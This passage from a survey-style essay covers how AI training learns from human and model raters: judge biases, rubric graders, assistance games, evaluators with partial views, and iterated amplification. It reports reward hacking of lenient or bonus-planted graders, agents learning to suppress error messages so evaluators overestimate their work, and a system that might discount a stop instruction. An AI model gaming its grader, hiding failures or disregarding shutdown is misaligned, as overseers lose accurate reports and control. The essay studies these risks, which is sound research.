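Model raters' preferences also depend on the order of the options, more so in smaller models. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 55 percent of the time, and a model matches them except that it adds 10 percentage points to whichever answer comes first. The model then gives A 65 percent when A comes first and 45 percent when B does. Averaging the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, recovers the 55 percent.

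A rater's preference for its own writing is harder to correct for. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that models recognize and favor text they wrote, and that they also favor text that is merely familiar. In RLAIF the rater and the policy often come from the same family of models, so the policy may start out writing in the style its rater favors.

Model raters may also find differences where people see none. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and models compared responses from a trained policy with responses from the model it started from. People called about 41 percent of the pairs a tie, while the majority of four models did so for 23 percent. The human raters were few and not experts, but if the result holds, training on the models' labels would push the policy toward distinctions its users don't notice.

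A rater's error matters in training if it is consistent. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one ends with a summary. If one human rater in ten always picks that answer and the other nine choose at random, it wins 55 percent of comparisons, and the score gap is 0.2. If the rater is a single model that picks it 90 percent of the time, the gap is 2.2. One person's quirks are diluted among many raters, but a single model's quirks affect every comparison. A policy trained on human ratings will therefore learn the errors that most people share, such as approving confident wrong answers, and a policy trained on a model's ratings can also learn errors that hardly anyone makes.

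In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a model judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings, the feature was too rare in the policy's ordinary answers for training to find. The policy learned soonest to exploit features that already tended to accompany good answers.

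Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that real graders make. Judged against the panel's verdicts, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 19.8 percent of the criteria for science answers and wrongly denied credit for 4.4 percent. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 5.5 percent and wrongly denied credit for 2.4 percent. They trained one policy with each grader in science and in medicine, and tracked the criteria for which each policy had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. This is another case of overoptimization, caused by a grader's leniency rather than a reward model's prediction errors.

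The policies mostly exploited three kinds of leniency, in fairly equal shares. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a point the answer never stated, or mistook a related idea for the one the criterion named. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. These are errors in checking answers against criteria, and flattery or a confident tone would do little to cause them.

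A stronger grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent covered errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. All these verdicts come from models, which may share blind spots.

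*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on a fixed template. This makes the listed criteria harder to game, but it does not add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Verifiable rewards

The substitution goes furthest when a program replaces the rater. Gunjal and colleagues treat the resulting verifiable reward as a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer matches the known correct one. No component predicts what a person would approve of, so tone, length and flattery don't affect the reward. Verifiable rewards are possible where a program can check correctness, mainly in mathematics, by comparing final answers, and in coding, by running tests. But people still choose the problems, supply the correct answers, write the tests and decide what counts as a match. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan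 and Srivastava, 2026), for instance, uses different matching rules for numbers, algebraic expressions and multiple-choice letters. The program also checks only what people thought to check, which in mathematics is usually the final answer and not the reasoning.

A "verifiable" reward can also depend on human judgment. Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose reward models write critiques, describe training such models with a verifiable reward that checks each verdict against a recorded preference label. The check is exact, but the label records a person's opinion of which reply was better, so a policy trained on that reward model is still learning to please a rater.

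## Human approval as the definition of the target or as evidence about it

In training, a rater's verdict can define the target, so that a good answer is simply one the rater approves of. Alternatively, it can be evidence about a separate target, such as what a person actually wants, in which case a system may infer that the rater made a mistake.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano has proposed AI agents for which human approval defines the target. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Abstract approval-direction* writes this as choosing the action a that maximizes V(a), where V(a) is that rating of a. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which works toward an outcome. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are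 good, even when it can see a winning move that the overseer would consider a blunder.

An approval-directed agent's action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the agent's decisions. Christiano would start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both in parallel. In return for this limit, he expects mistakes to do less damage. A goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its developers. If an approval-directed agent's overseer is tired and rates carelessly, the agent works carelessly, and somebody soon notices. He grants that if developers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, the agent might have a motive to deceive them.

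The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent that puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 1 percent and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer would instead rate a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995 (0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01), which is higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so the agent takes the detour.

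The agent still needs a human model to predict the overseer's ratings, but that model does not identify which ratings are mistaken. An overseer might rate an action highly because they misunderstand it. Christiano proposes that the overseer's approval also govern the agent's internal steps, since an overseer would not approve of a search for actions that exploit their misunderstandings. This works only if the overseer can understand those steps. Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating among many also favors actions that the predictor overrates, a problem that Gao and colleagues measured in best-of-n sampling.

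### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the target in the person's goals instead. They describe a game between a person H and a robot R, which researchers now usually call an assistance game:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, T gives the probabilities of moving between them, and γ is the discount factor, as in IRL. A_H and A_R are the actions open to the person and the robot. Θ is the set of things the person might want, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for a step if they want θ. The starting state and θ are drawn from the probability distribution P₀. The person learns θ, while the robot knows only P₀. At each step both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward.

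The robot's objective is the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, the parameters of the person's reward. The person's actions, including approval, can affect the robot's later choices by changing that belief.

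In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. A robot that expects people to work this way learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each and the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the reward from the person's items by 0.02 and raises the reward from the robot's by 4.1.

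Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this pair of strategies is not always the best. The best pair assumes that the person and robot can coordinate before the person learns θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) develops the case in which the person acts partly to teach and the robot treats each action as a deliberate cue. It solves the game exactly when a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

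### How much an approval proves

Suppose that a system's work is good half the time, that a person approves of good work with probability 0.9, and that they approve of bad work with probability e. After an approval, the chance that the work is good is

P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × e)

Suppose a piece of work has a 0.5 chance of being good, and a human evaluator approves good work with probability 0.9 and bad work with probability e. If e is 0.1, approval raises the chance that the work is good from 0.5 to 0.9. If bad work looks good and e is 0.6, approval raises it only to 0.6. If e is 0.9, approval carries no information about whether the work is good.

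The two designs can then lead to different choices of method. Suppose two methods succeed equally often, but one leaves its failures visible (e = 0.1) and the other disguises them (e = 0.6). The person approves of the first method's work 50 percent of the time and of the second's 75 percent. If approval defines success, the second method is much better. A system that treats approval as evidence, and knows both error rates, expects equally good work from either, but has some reason to prefer the first because the person's reaction to it will be more informative.

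That system needs an estimate of e. If a person approves 75 percent of the work, half of it may be good with e at 0.6, or 81 percent may be good with e at 0.1. More approvals cannot distinguish these cases, for the same reason that watching behavior cannot by itself separate goals from mistakes. A system that assumes e is 0.1 when it is 0.6 will be 90 percent sure that work is good when it should be 60 percent sure.

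*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies mistakes about which options a person considered. A shopper might buy expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both would conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In simulated grid worlds, the harm varied widely with the type of error. The error does no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from the options they had and the options the robot thinks they had, and if each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. In the worst case, the person's choice is, under their true reward, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly toward the opposite of what they want. This can happen when the best option is one that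 only the robot thinks the person had.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person may also approve of bad work because they never saw what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes evaluators who see a log, a summary or a screen and form a belief about what actually happened. The paper assumes that evaluators compare outcomes by the Boltzmann formula, using each outcome's expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator.

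In their main example, an agent installs graphics software and can then skip a second package or try to install it, with the option of adding a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the evaluator thinks a log with no mention of the package means a hidden failure half the time, they value that log at −3, so hiding a failure scores higher than showing it. If they think it means a hidden failure 90 percent of the time, they value it at −5.4, and showing the failure scores higher.

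Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better to the evaluator and leads them to overestimate its work by more.
- Overjustification means that the policy earns less true reward and leads them to underestimate its work by less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

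"When Your AIs Deceive You" considers an evaluator whose observations depend only on what happened, with no randomness. It proves that if a policy is best in the evaluator's judgment but not in truth, it must show at least one of two failures when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. One is deceptive inflation, where the evaluator overestimates the policy more. The other is overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward and the evaluator underestimates it less. The result also covers direct preference optimization, since removing the reward network doesn't show the evaluator anything more.

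They then tested the learning algorithm on simulated evaluators in two installation tasks, giving it each evaluator's exact beliefs. In the second task, a successful install leaves no message unless the agent turns on long logs, which the evaluator dislikes reading.

| Evaluator's view of a silent log | Standard RLHF learned to | With beliefs modeled, it learned to |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
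| Task 1: 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install openly, though skipping was better | Skip the install (best) |
| Task 2: 90% chance of a successful install | Skip the install | Install with normal logs (best) |
| Task 2: 10% chance of a successful install | Install with long logs | Install with normal logs (best) |

A successful install is also less likely in the second case. Modeling beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck.

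The first task is hard to correct because a successful install looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely and the average is 5, the data fit a value of 5 for each, but also 10 with errors suppressed and 0 without. A learner that adopts the second pair of values will hide errors even with a perfect model of the evaluator. Some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF would.

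Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided the feedback leaves no ambiguity about those values. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results for IRL. But an engineer would still have to know what evaluators believe about thousands of possible histories, and people don't hold beliefs that detailed. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what people expect about the few features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory of such features and of when one belief model can "cover" for another.

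Treating approval as evidence does not guarantee openness either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly may have reason to interfere with what the person observes, for instance because this is its only way to communicate something it alone knows.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the two share a reward of 1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect one. The player never rates the assistant, which has only the player's actions to learn from. If it builds a wall too high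 and the player knocks off one block, it should infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task, even after careful tuning. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing the plan from acting on the guess. Their network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses both predictions to choose an action. With a simulated player on unfamiliar houses, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with at most 7 percent for the standard algorithm. The player's own building actions fell from 200 to 158.

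Solving the game requires a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight models of a player. Two models maximized reward without using any recordings, one of them only approximately, following the Boltzmann formula. Three were behavioral clones, and three combined a clone with planning. The table gives the two reward-based models and the best clone with and without planning.

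| Model of the player | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximizing planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | n/a | 80% |

The clone predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors compounded. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with clones that plan did best. An assistant trained with a fast and nearly faultless partner will misinterpret a person who pauses or misplaces a block.

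Sixteen people each built a house alone, with the assistant trained with the planning clone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the helpfulness of the assistant trained with the planning clone 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert, and needed significantly fewer building actions with it than when they worked alone.

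Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF that removes the incentive to deceive, because reward depends on the person's true goal rather than their feedback. Their experiment supports this only in part. They did not compare the assistant with one trained by RLHF, since a rater can hardly judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The training program also had every plan and could score each block exactly, so the assistant could not earn more reward by deceiving anyone. This kind of scoring is not available for tasks such as career advice, where nobody has an exact plan of what the person wants.

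### Changing the simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for chatbots, in which the goal is a written task that the assistant can't see. One language model plays the user, and another checks at the end whether the assistant completed the task. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in a very similar way and varied only the simulated user. The simulated user and two model judges were given the user's goal, and the assistant had to work it out from the conversation.

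In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a model told to play a user beat the untrained assistant 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58 percent of the time. On a benchmark of real conversations, a larger role-playing model did not help, but increasing the size of the fine-tuned model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate over the untrained assistant from 68 to 75 percent. The gains from the fine-tuned user model were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and insignificant in mathematics and coding.

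These results show that a poor human model can cancel the benefit of training with real people, which Laidlaw and colleagues could show only with simulated ones. But the simulated user supplies only the messages, and the reward still comes from model judges, whose errors an assistant can learn to exploit. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an outside judge with rewards that the simulated user generates itself, which make the simulated user's satisfaction the definition of success again.

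In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the assistant learn without any fixed model of the person. In each round the person has a preference and acts on it, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. Their method guarantees a total reward of about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over many rounds. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction of that reward, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Learning may be slow, since halving the guaranteed shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

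The assistant needs no theory of how the person chooses, but the guarantee holds only if the person also follows a learning rule that seldom changes strategy. The human model is therefore, in effect, a requirement on how the person behaves. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, whereas a user's approval may not reveal it.

### Where ordinary RLHF falls

In theory, RLHF treats human approval as evidence about the target. Lang and colleagues describe RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, in which the person can act only by stating preferences, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* calls it an algorithm for solving assistance games.

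The Bradley–Terry formula allows for raters' random slips but not for biases they share, such as the 60 percent preference for a confident wrong answer. When raters err systematically, RLHF in practice treats their approval as the definition of the target. It also lacks the protections in Christiano's proposal, because its raters seldom consider an answer at length and its policy trains directly on the score.

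Developers' descriptions of their own work treat human approval sometimes as the definition of the target and sometimes as evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues describe RLHF as training a model to produce the responses annotators prefer by criteria such as helpfulness, which is close to defining the target by approval. Lang and colleagues note that raters may be applying a company's written rules, in which case their choices are evidence about what the rules require. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI treats a thumbs-up as fallible evidence. The reward signal had no term for users' errors, so the developers could correct for those errors only through other signals and the signals' weights.

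### Whose errors the system keeps

An approval-directed agent whose overseer prefers a confident wrong answer will give that answer. Christiano's definition refers to what the overseer would think upon reflection, which might exclude such mistakes. But if the agent learns from quick ratings, it has to estimate how they differ from considered ones, which requires a theory of human error. The design avoids needing that theory only if the overseer deliberates over the examples the agent learns from.

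Treating approval as evidence can correct a bias that the designer knows about, as it did in three of the four installation cases, but its failures may be harder to contain. If approval defines the target, harm is limited to things the overseer would approve of, whereas a system that treats approval as evidence can do things the overseer would reject if its model of their mistakes is wrong. A system that believes people often approve by mistake may also believe that they object by mistake, and discount an instruction to stop. Using approval as the definition therefore seems safer where the overseer can understand what the system is doing, and the case for using it as evidence grows as the system does more work that the overseer can't see.

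Developers can sometimes measure the error rate instead of assuming it. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap judgments based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. Suppose a person approves of 75 percent of a system's work, and a full investigation of 100 approved items finds that 60 are good. Then about 45 percent of all the work is both good and approved. If the person approves of 90 percent of good work, half of all the work is good, and e, the share of bad work that the person approves, is 0.6. This method requires an investigator who can tell good work from bad, so it fails for a fake diamond that nobody can distinguish from the real one.

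## Iterated amplification and HCH as models of human deliberation

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too large for anyone to judge, even with careful investigation. For example, a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system could wait ten years to see how each performs, but that is too slow for training an AI system. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The training aims at the conclusion a person would reach if they could delegate without limit, so it depends on a model of how people deliberate.

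### Humans consulting HCH

In January 2016, Christiano gave this ideal a precise definition. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

The definition is easier to follow in stages. Let H(q; M) be the answer that Hugh gives to question q when he can consult M. Then

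HCH₀(q) = H(q; no one)

HCHₙ₊₁(q) = H(q; HCHₙ)

HCH is the limit of these stages, if their answers converge. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a town should replace its buses with trams, and everyone with helpers asks two questions. At stage 1, Hugh asks one copy what trams would cost and another how many people would ride them, then weighs the two answers. At stage 2, the copy with the cost question asks one more copy about track and another about vehicles. By stage 10 the tree contains 2,047 people, counting Hugh, and each has done only a short piece of work.

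Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. It gives an approval-directed agent an account of what its overseer would think upon reflection. HCH is an explicit human model, but the designer specifies only how the copies are organized, not how each of them thinks, so the model has no β and no formula for mistakes. It does assume that a person's considered judgment is whatever a tree of briefly consulted copies would conclude, though someone who studied the question alone for ten years might conclude something else.

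Nobody can run HCH, so Christiano also defined versions that a computer could approximate. In one, an algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. This system can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is about the answers he receives, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do.

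### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method. They write H for the person and X for the system in training. Amplify(H, X) is the person working with several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person takes a question Q, asks a sub-question Q₁ and receives X's answer A₁. After k such exchanges, the person writes a final answer A. A program records the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
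2. A second network, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions they ask and what they finally answer.
3. H′ takes the person's place and works with X on many more questions.
4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without asking sub-questions.

At first X answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Amplify(H, X), the person working with X's help, stays slightly more capable than X, which is trained to match it. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It may reach its answers in a completely different way than the team would, because it is trained only on questions and final answers, not on the decompositions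 that produced them.

H′ is a model of human judgment, trained by behavioral cloning to imitate how one person splits questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data than a clone of someone doing the whole task, since it learns only the individual steps. The person has to keep supplying transcripts, because the answers of X, the question-answering model, change during training and H′ must predict how the person would respond to the new ones. Mistakes in H′ can enter the answers X is trained on.

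Christiano and colleagues contrast amplification with inverse reinforcement learning, which would need a model of people's cognitive limits to handle tasks beyond human ability, and observation can't identify that model. Amplification uses the person's steps as they are, without separating goals from errors, so it has no way to remove the errors.

### Running the loop without a person

The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program instead of a person as H, in five artificial tasks whose answers a computer could check.

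| Task | Question | Calls to the program that split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is item x after k identical shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | 6,000 |
| Labeled groups | What label belongs to the group that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |
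| Pattern sum | What do all the values matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

In the first task, the program might have to find an item's position after 13 shuffles. It asks X where the item is after 6 shuffles, asks where an item at that position would be after 6 more, and then looks up where the last shuffle moves it. X learned to answer such questions for up to 63 shuffles of 64 items.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while X needed only thousands of calls to the program that split questions, as the table shows. Christiano and colleagues warn that a realistic task would need far more calls.

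The experiments show that the loop can run stably without human judgment, even though X learns partly from its own answers and nothing outside the loop scores them. H is a program in these experiments, so the network H′ models a program and the setup contains no human model. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested this kind of setup a few months later.

The program could replace the person because its rules already determined the right answer. But in the transit example, someone has to decide how to weigh a cheap fare against a quiet street, or costs now against costs in thirty years. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgments from how a person combines the answers. They also note that developers with an outside measure of quality wouldn't need a person to propose a decomposition, because an AI system could search for the one that worked best. So a program can most easily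 replace the person on tasks that least need amplification.

The paper also notes that its experiments give no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy decompositions they would use. The training questions also have to cover every sub-question that comes up. The researchers could arrange this for shuffles, but a designer would have to work out how to do it for transit.

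### How errors add up

Suppose Hugh's tree has ten levels below the root and each copy above the bottom level asks two questions, which gives 2,047 answers. If each answer has an independent 0.1 percent chance of introducing a new mistake, the chance that none does is 0.999 to the power 2,047, or about 13 percent.

The root can still be right when some answers are wrong, because people may notice a bad sub-answer or give it little weight. Let c be the chance that a wrong sub-answer spoils the answer above it. If p is the error rate at one level, the rate at the next level up is roughly

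0.001 + 2c × p

as long as errors are rare. At c = 1, every mistake reaches the root, which is wrong about 87 percent of the time. At c = 0.5 it is wrong about 1.1 percent of the time, and at c = 0.25 about 0.2 percent, however deep the tree. With two sub-questions each, mistakes fade on the way up only if each one is more likely to be caught or ignored than to do damage.

Checks lower c, but people can also carry them out badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person checking a model's claims over several rounds, separately bounds how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In the 2018 experiments, the program returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, if X named a first step on a route and the program found no link to that point, it gave no distance.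 The program could do this because it could look up individual facts and always get the truth, which is impossible for a question like how many people will ride a tram. Debate reduces the amount of checking by having a judge examine a single branch of the tree.

If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the chance that every majority answer is right rises from 13 percent to more than 99 percent. But copies of the same person share that person's misconceptions, and voting doesn't remove them. If half of the errors are shared and half are independent, the chance rises only to about 36 percent.

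One critic of HCH argues that a large tree also selects for messages that people feel compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a stirring argument. Each copy that finds the argument compelling passes it further up the tree. In a huge tree many such messages would compete, and the most compelling would reach the top. This could happen even if every copy is honest and trying to help.

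Two replies propose ways to weaken this selection. One is to put the copies in a laboratory, where they can test many of the sub-answers by experiment. The other is to devote 90 or even 99 percent of the tree's labor, a larger share than any human institution could spare, to checking other copies' work and finding better ways to organize it. The critic answered that designing those checks looks about as hard as the alignment problem itself.

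### Whether hard questions can be divided

The main assumption of iterated amplification is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, because organizations often outperform individuals and copies of X should be easier to manage than employees. Each copy is trained only to answer its question, so there are no office politics or conflicting interests. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that people can do in parallel. Even if the division of work is so inefficient that ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from.

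The critic replies that only some problems divide well. Factories divide car-making into simple jobs, and competitive markets divide production among firms. A group can always match an individual by having one member do everything, so the hypothesis is about whether a group can succeed when no member does a large share of the work. A method that relies on dividing every part of a hard problem can fail if a single part won't divide.

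Much of the dispute is about why human organizations fail to coordinate. One defender of the idea, who has doubts about HCH for other reasons, points out that economists usually explain such failures by conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. The critic answers that startups of about 20 people who nearly all share the same goals still have plenty of coordination problems, because it is hard to tell whose work contributed to the result. Another participant describes a group of housemates early in the pandemic who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out, until they began charging themselves a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price let everyone see how much an outing burdened the others, which good intentions had not done. The defender replies that HCH has unlimited free labor with which to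 work out such burdens. That may be true of HCH, but a developer who approximates it has to pay to run every copy.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are hard to break into parts by keeping the task whole and dividing the supervision by field of expertise. An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a particular option, and training can use these partial verdicts. A heart specialist, for instance, might rule out a heart condition without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

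### What short-lived copies forget

A person who spends a year on a problem builds up knowledge that they could not write down in full, but the copies in HCH start fresh with each question. Developers have a practical reason to prefer brief work, since they can record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes but not for ten years. It is unclear whether many short efforts add up to one long one. For instance, a tree of people who have never opened a physics textbook might not be able to solve the book's hardest exercise, or it might.

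In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tested this in a relay. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line bug was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes listed a clear next step. On other problems, reading the notes took the whole turn.

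This is weak evidence against HCH. The players had little practice, the organizers did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone, and each player continued the last one's work instead of answering a separate sub-question. Defenders of HCH also had in mind much larger trees, with machine learning to help split the questions and a store of strategies that had worked before, and did not expect a small group to solve hard textbook exercises. But the relay does show that handing over the right information matters a lot.

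One remedy is to let copies persist. In strong HCH, a later variant, a person can ask follow-up questions of a copy they have already consulted. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes how this could work in software. Each reply includes a pointer to the copy's new state, and the person can send further messages to any earlier state as often as they like. A program can do this by replaying the conversation, but a real person can't return to the state they were in before reading a message. If a copy of X is already more capable than the person, persistence might also mean that the person's own coordination contributes little, since they might do best to question that one copy repeatedly.

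In the 2018 method, knowledge can also accumulate in X, which keeps learning throughout training. Christiano and colleagues expected that X might learn to treat a problem as a whole. Later copies of X would then know more than earlier ones, even though each copy forgets its conversation. It is unknown how much of a specialist's knowledge X could acquire this way, because it can still learn only from questions that H′ and the current X can answer together.

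### Decomposition with language models

Researchers have since applied parts of amplification to language models. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. People could judge each step without having read the book. The text's length determined how the task was divided, so nobody had to decide which questions to ask.

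The model in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the role of H′. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations in which people split a sentence into factual claims, searched for evidence on each, and combined the verdicts. On 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers, the model rated accuracy correctly 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters without its help. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the advantage came from splitting the sentences. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a tree to gather instructions. It divides a large request into small decisions, and the user chooses or ranks options at each, so someone without expertise can guide a project they could not specify in full.

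Decomposition can also lose the purpose of a task. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting questions between a model and a person helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-questions were about the conversation's content, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so each person could answer their part correctly without helping to reach a verdict.

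When Shi and colleagues adapted this method for safety tasks, they had the model explain how each sub-question related to the overall aim. Raters with this help were about as accurate overall as raters without it, but they corrected fewer of the model's errors. The raters had little left to decide. On one set of questions about different cultures, for example, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the sub-answers. In amplification, the person is supposed to contribute the judgment that combines the parts, and a person who mostly approves the model's suggestions adds little of that judgment.

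Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification among techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. That still appears true of the full method in October 2026, although the book summary work tested a simpler, related method. Shi and colleagues, writing that month, say it is an open question which tasks can be usefully divided. None of these projects trains a system on a person's own decompositions and then uses the improved system to answer the next round of sub-questions.

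## What debate assumes about its judge

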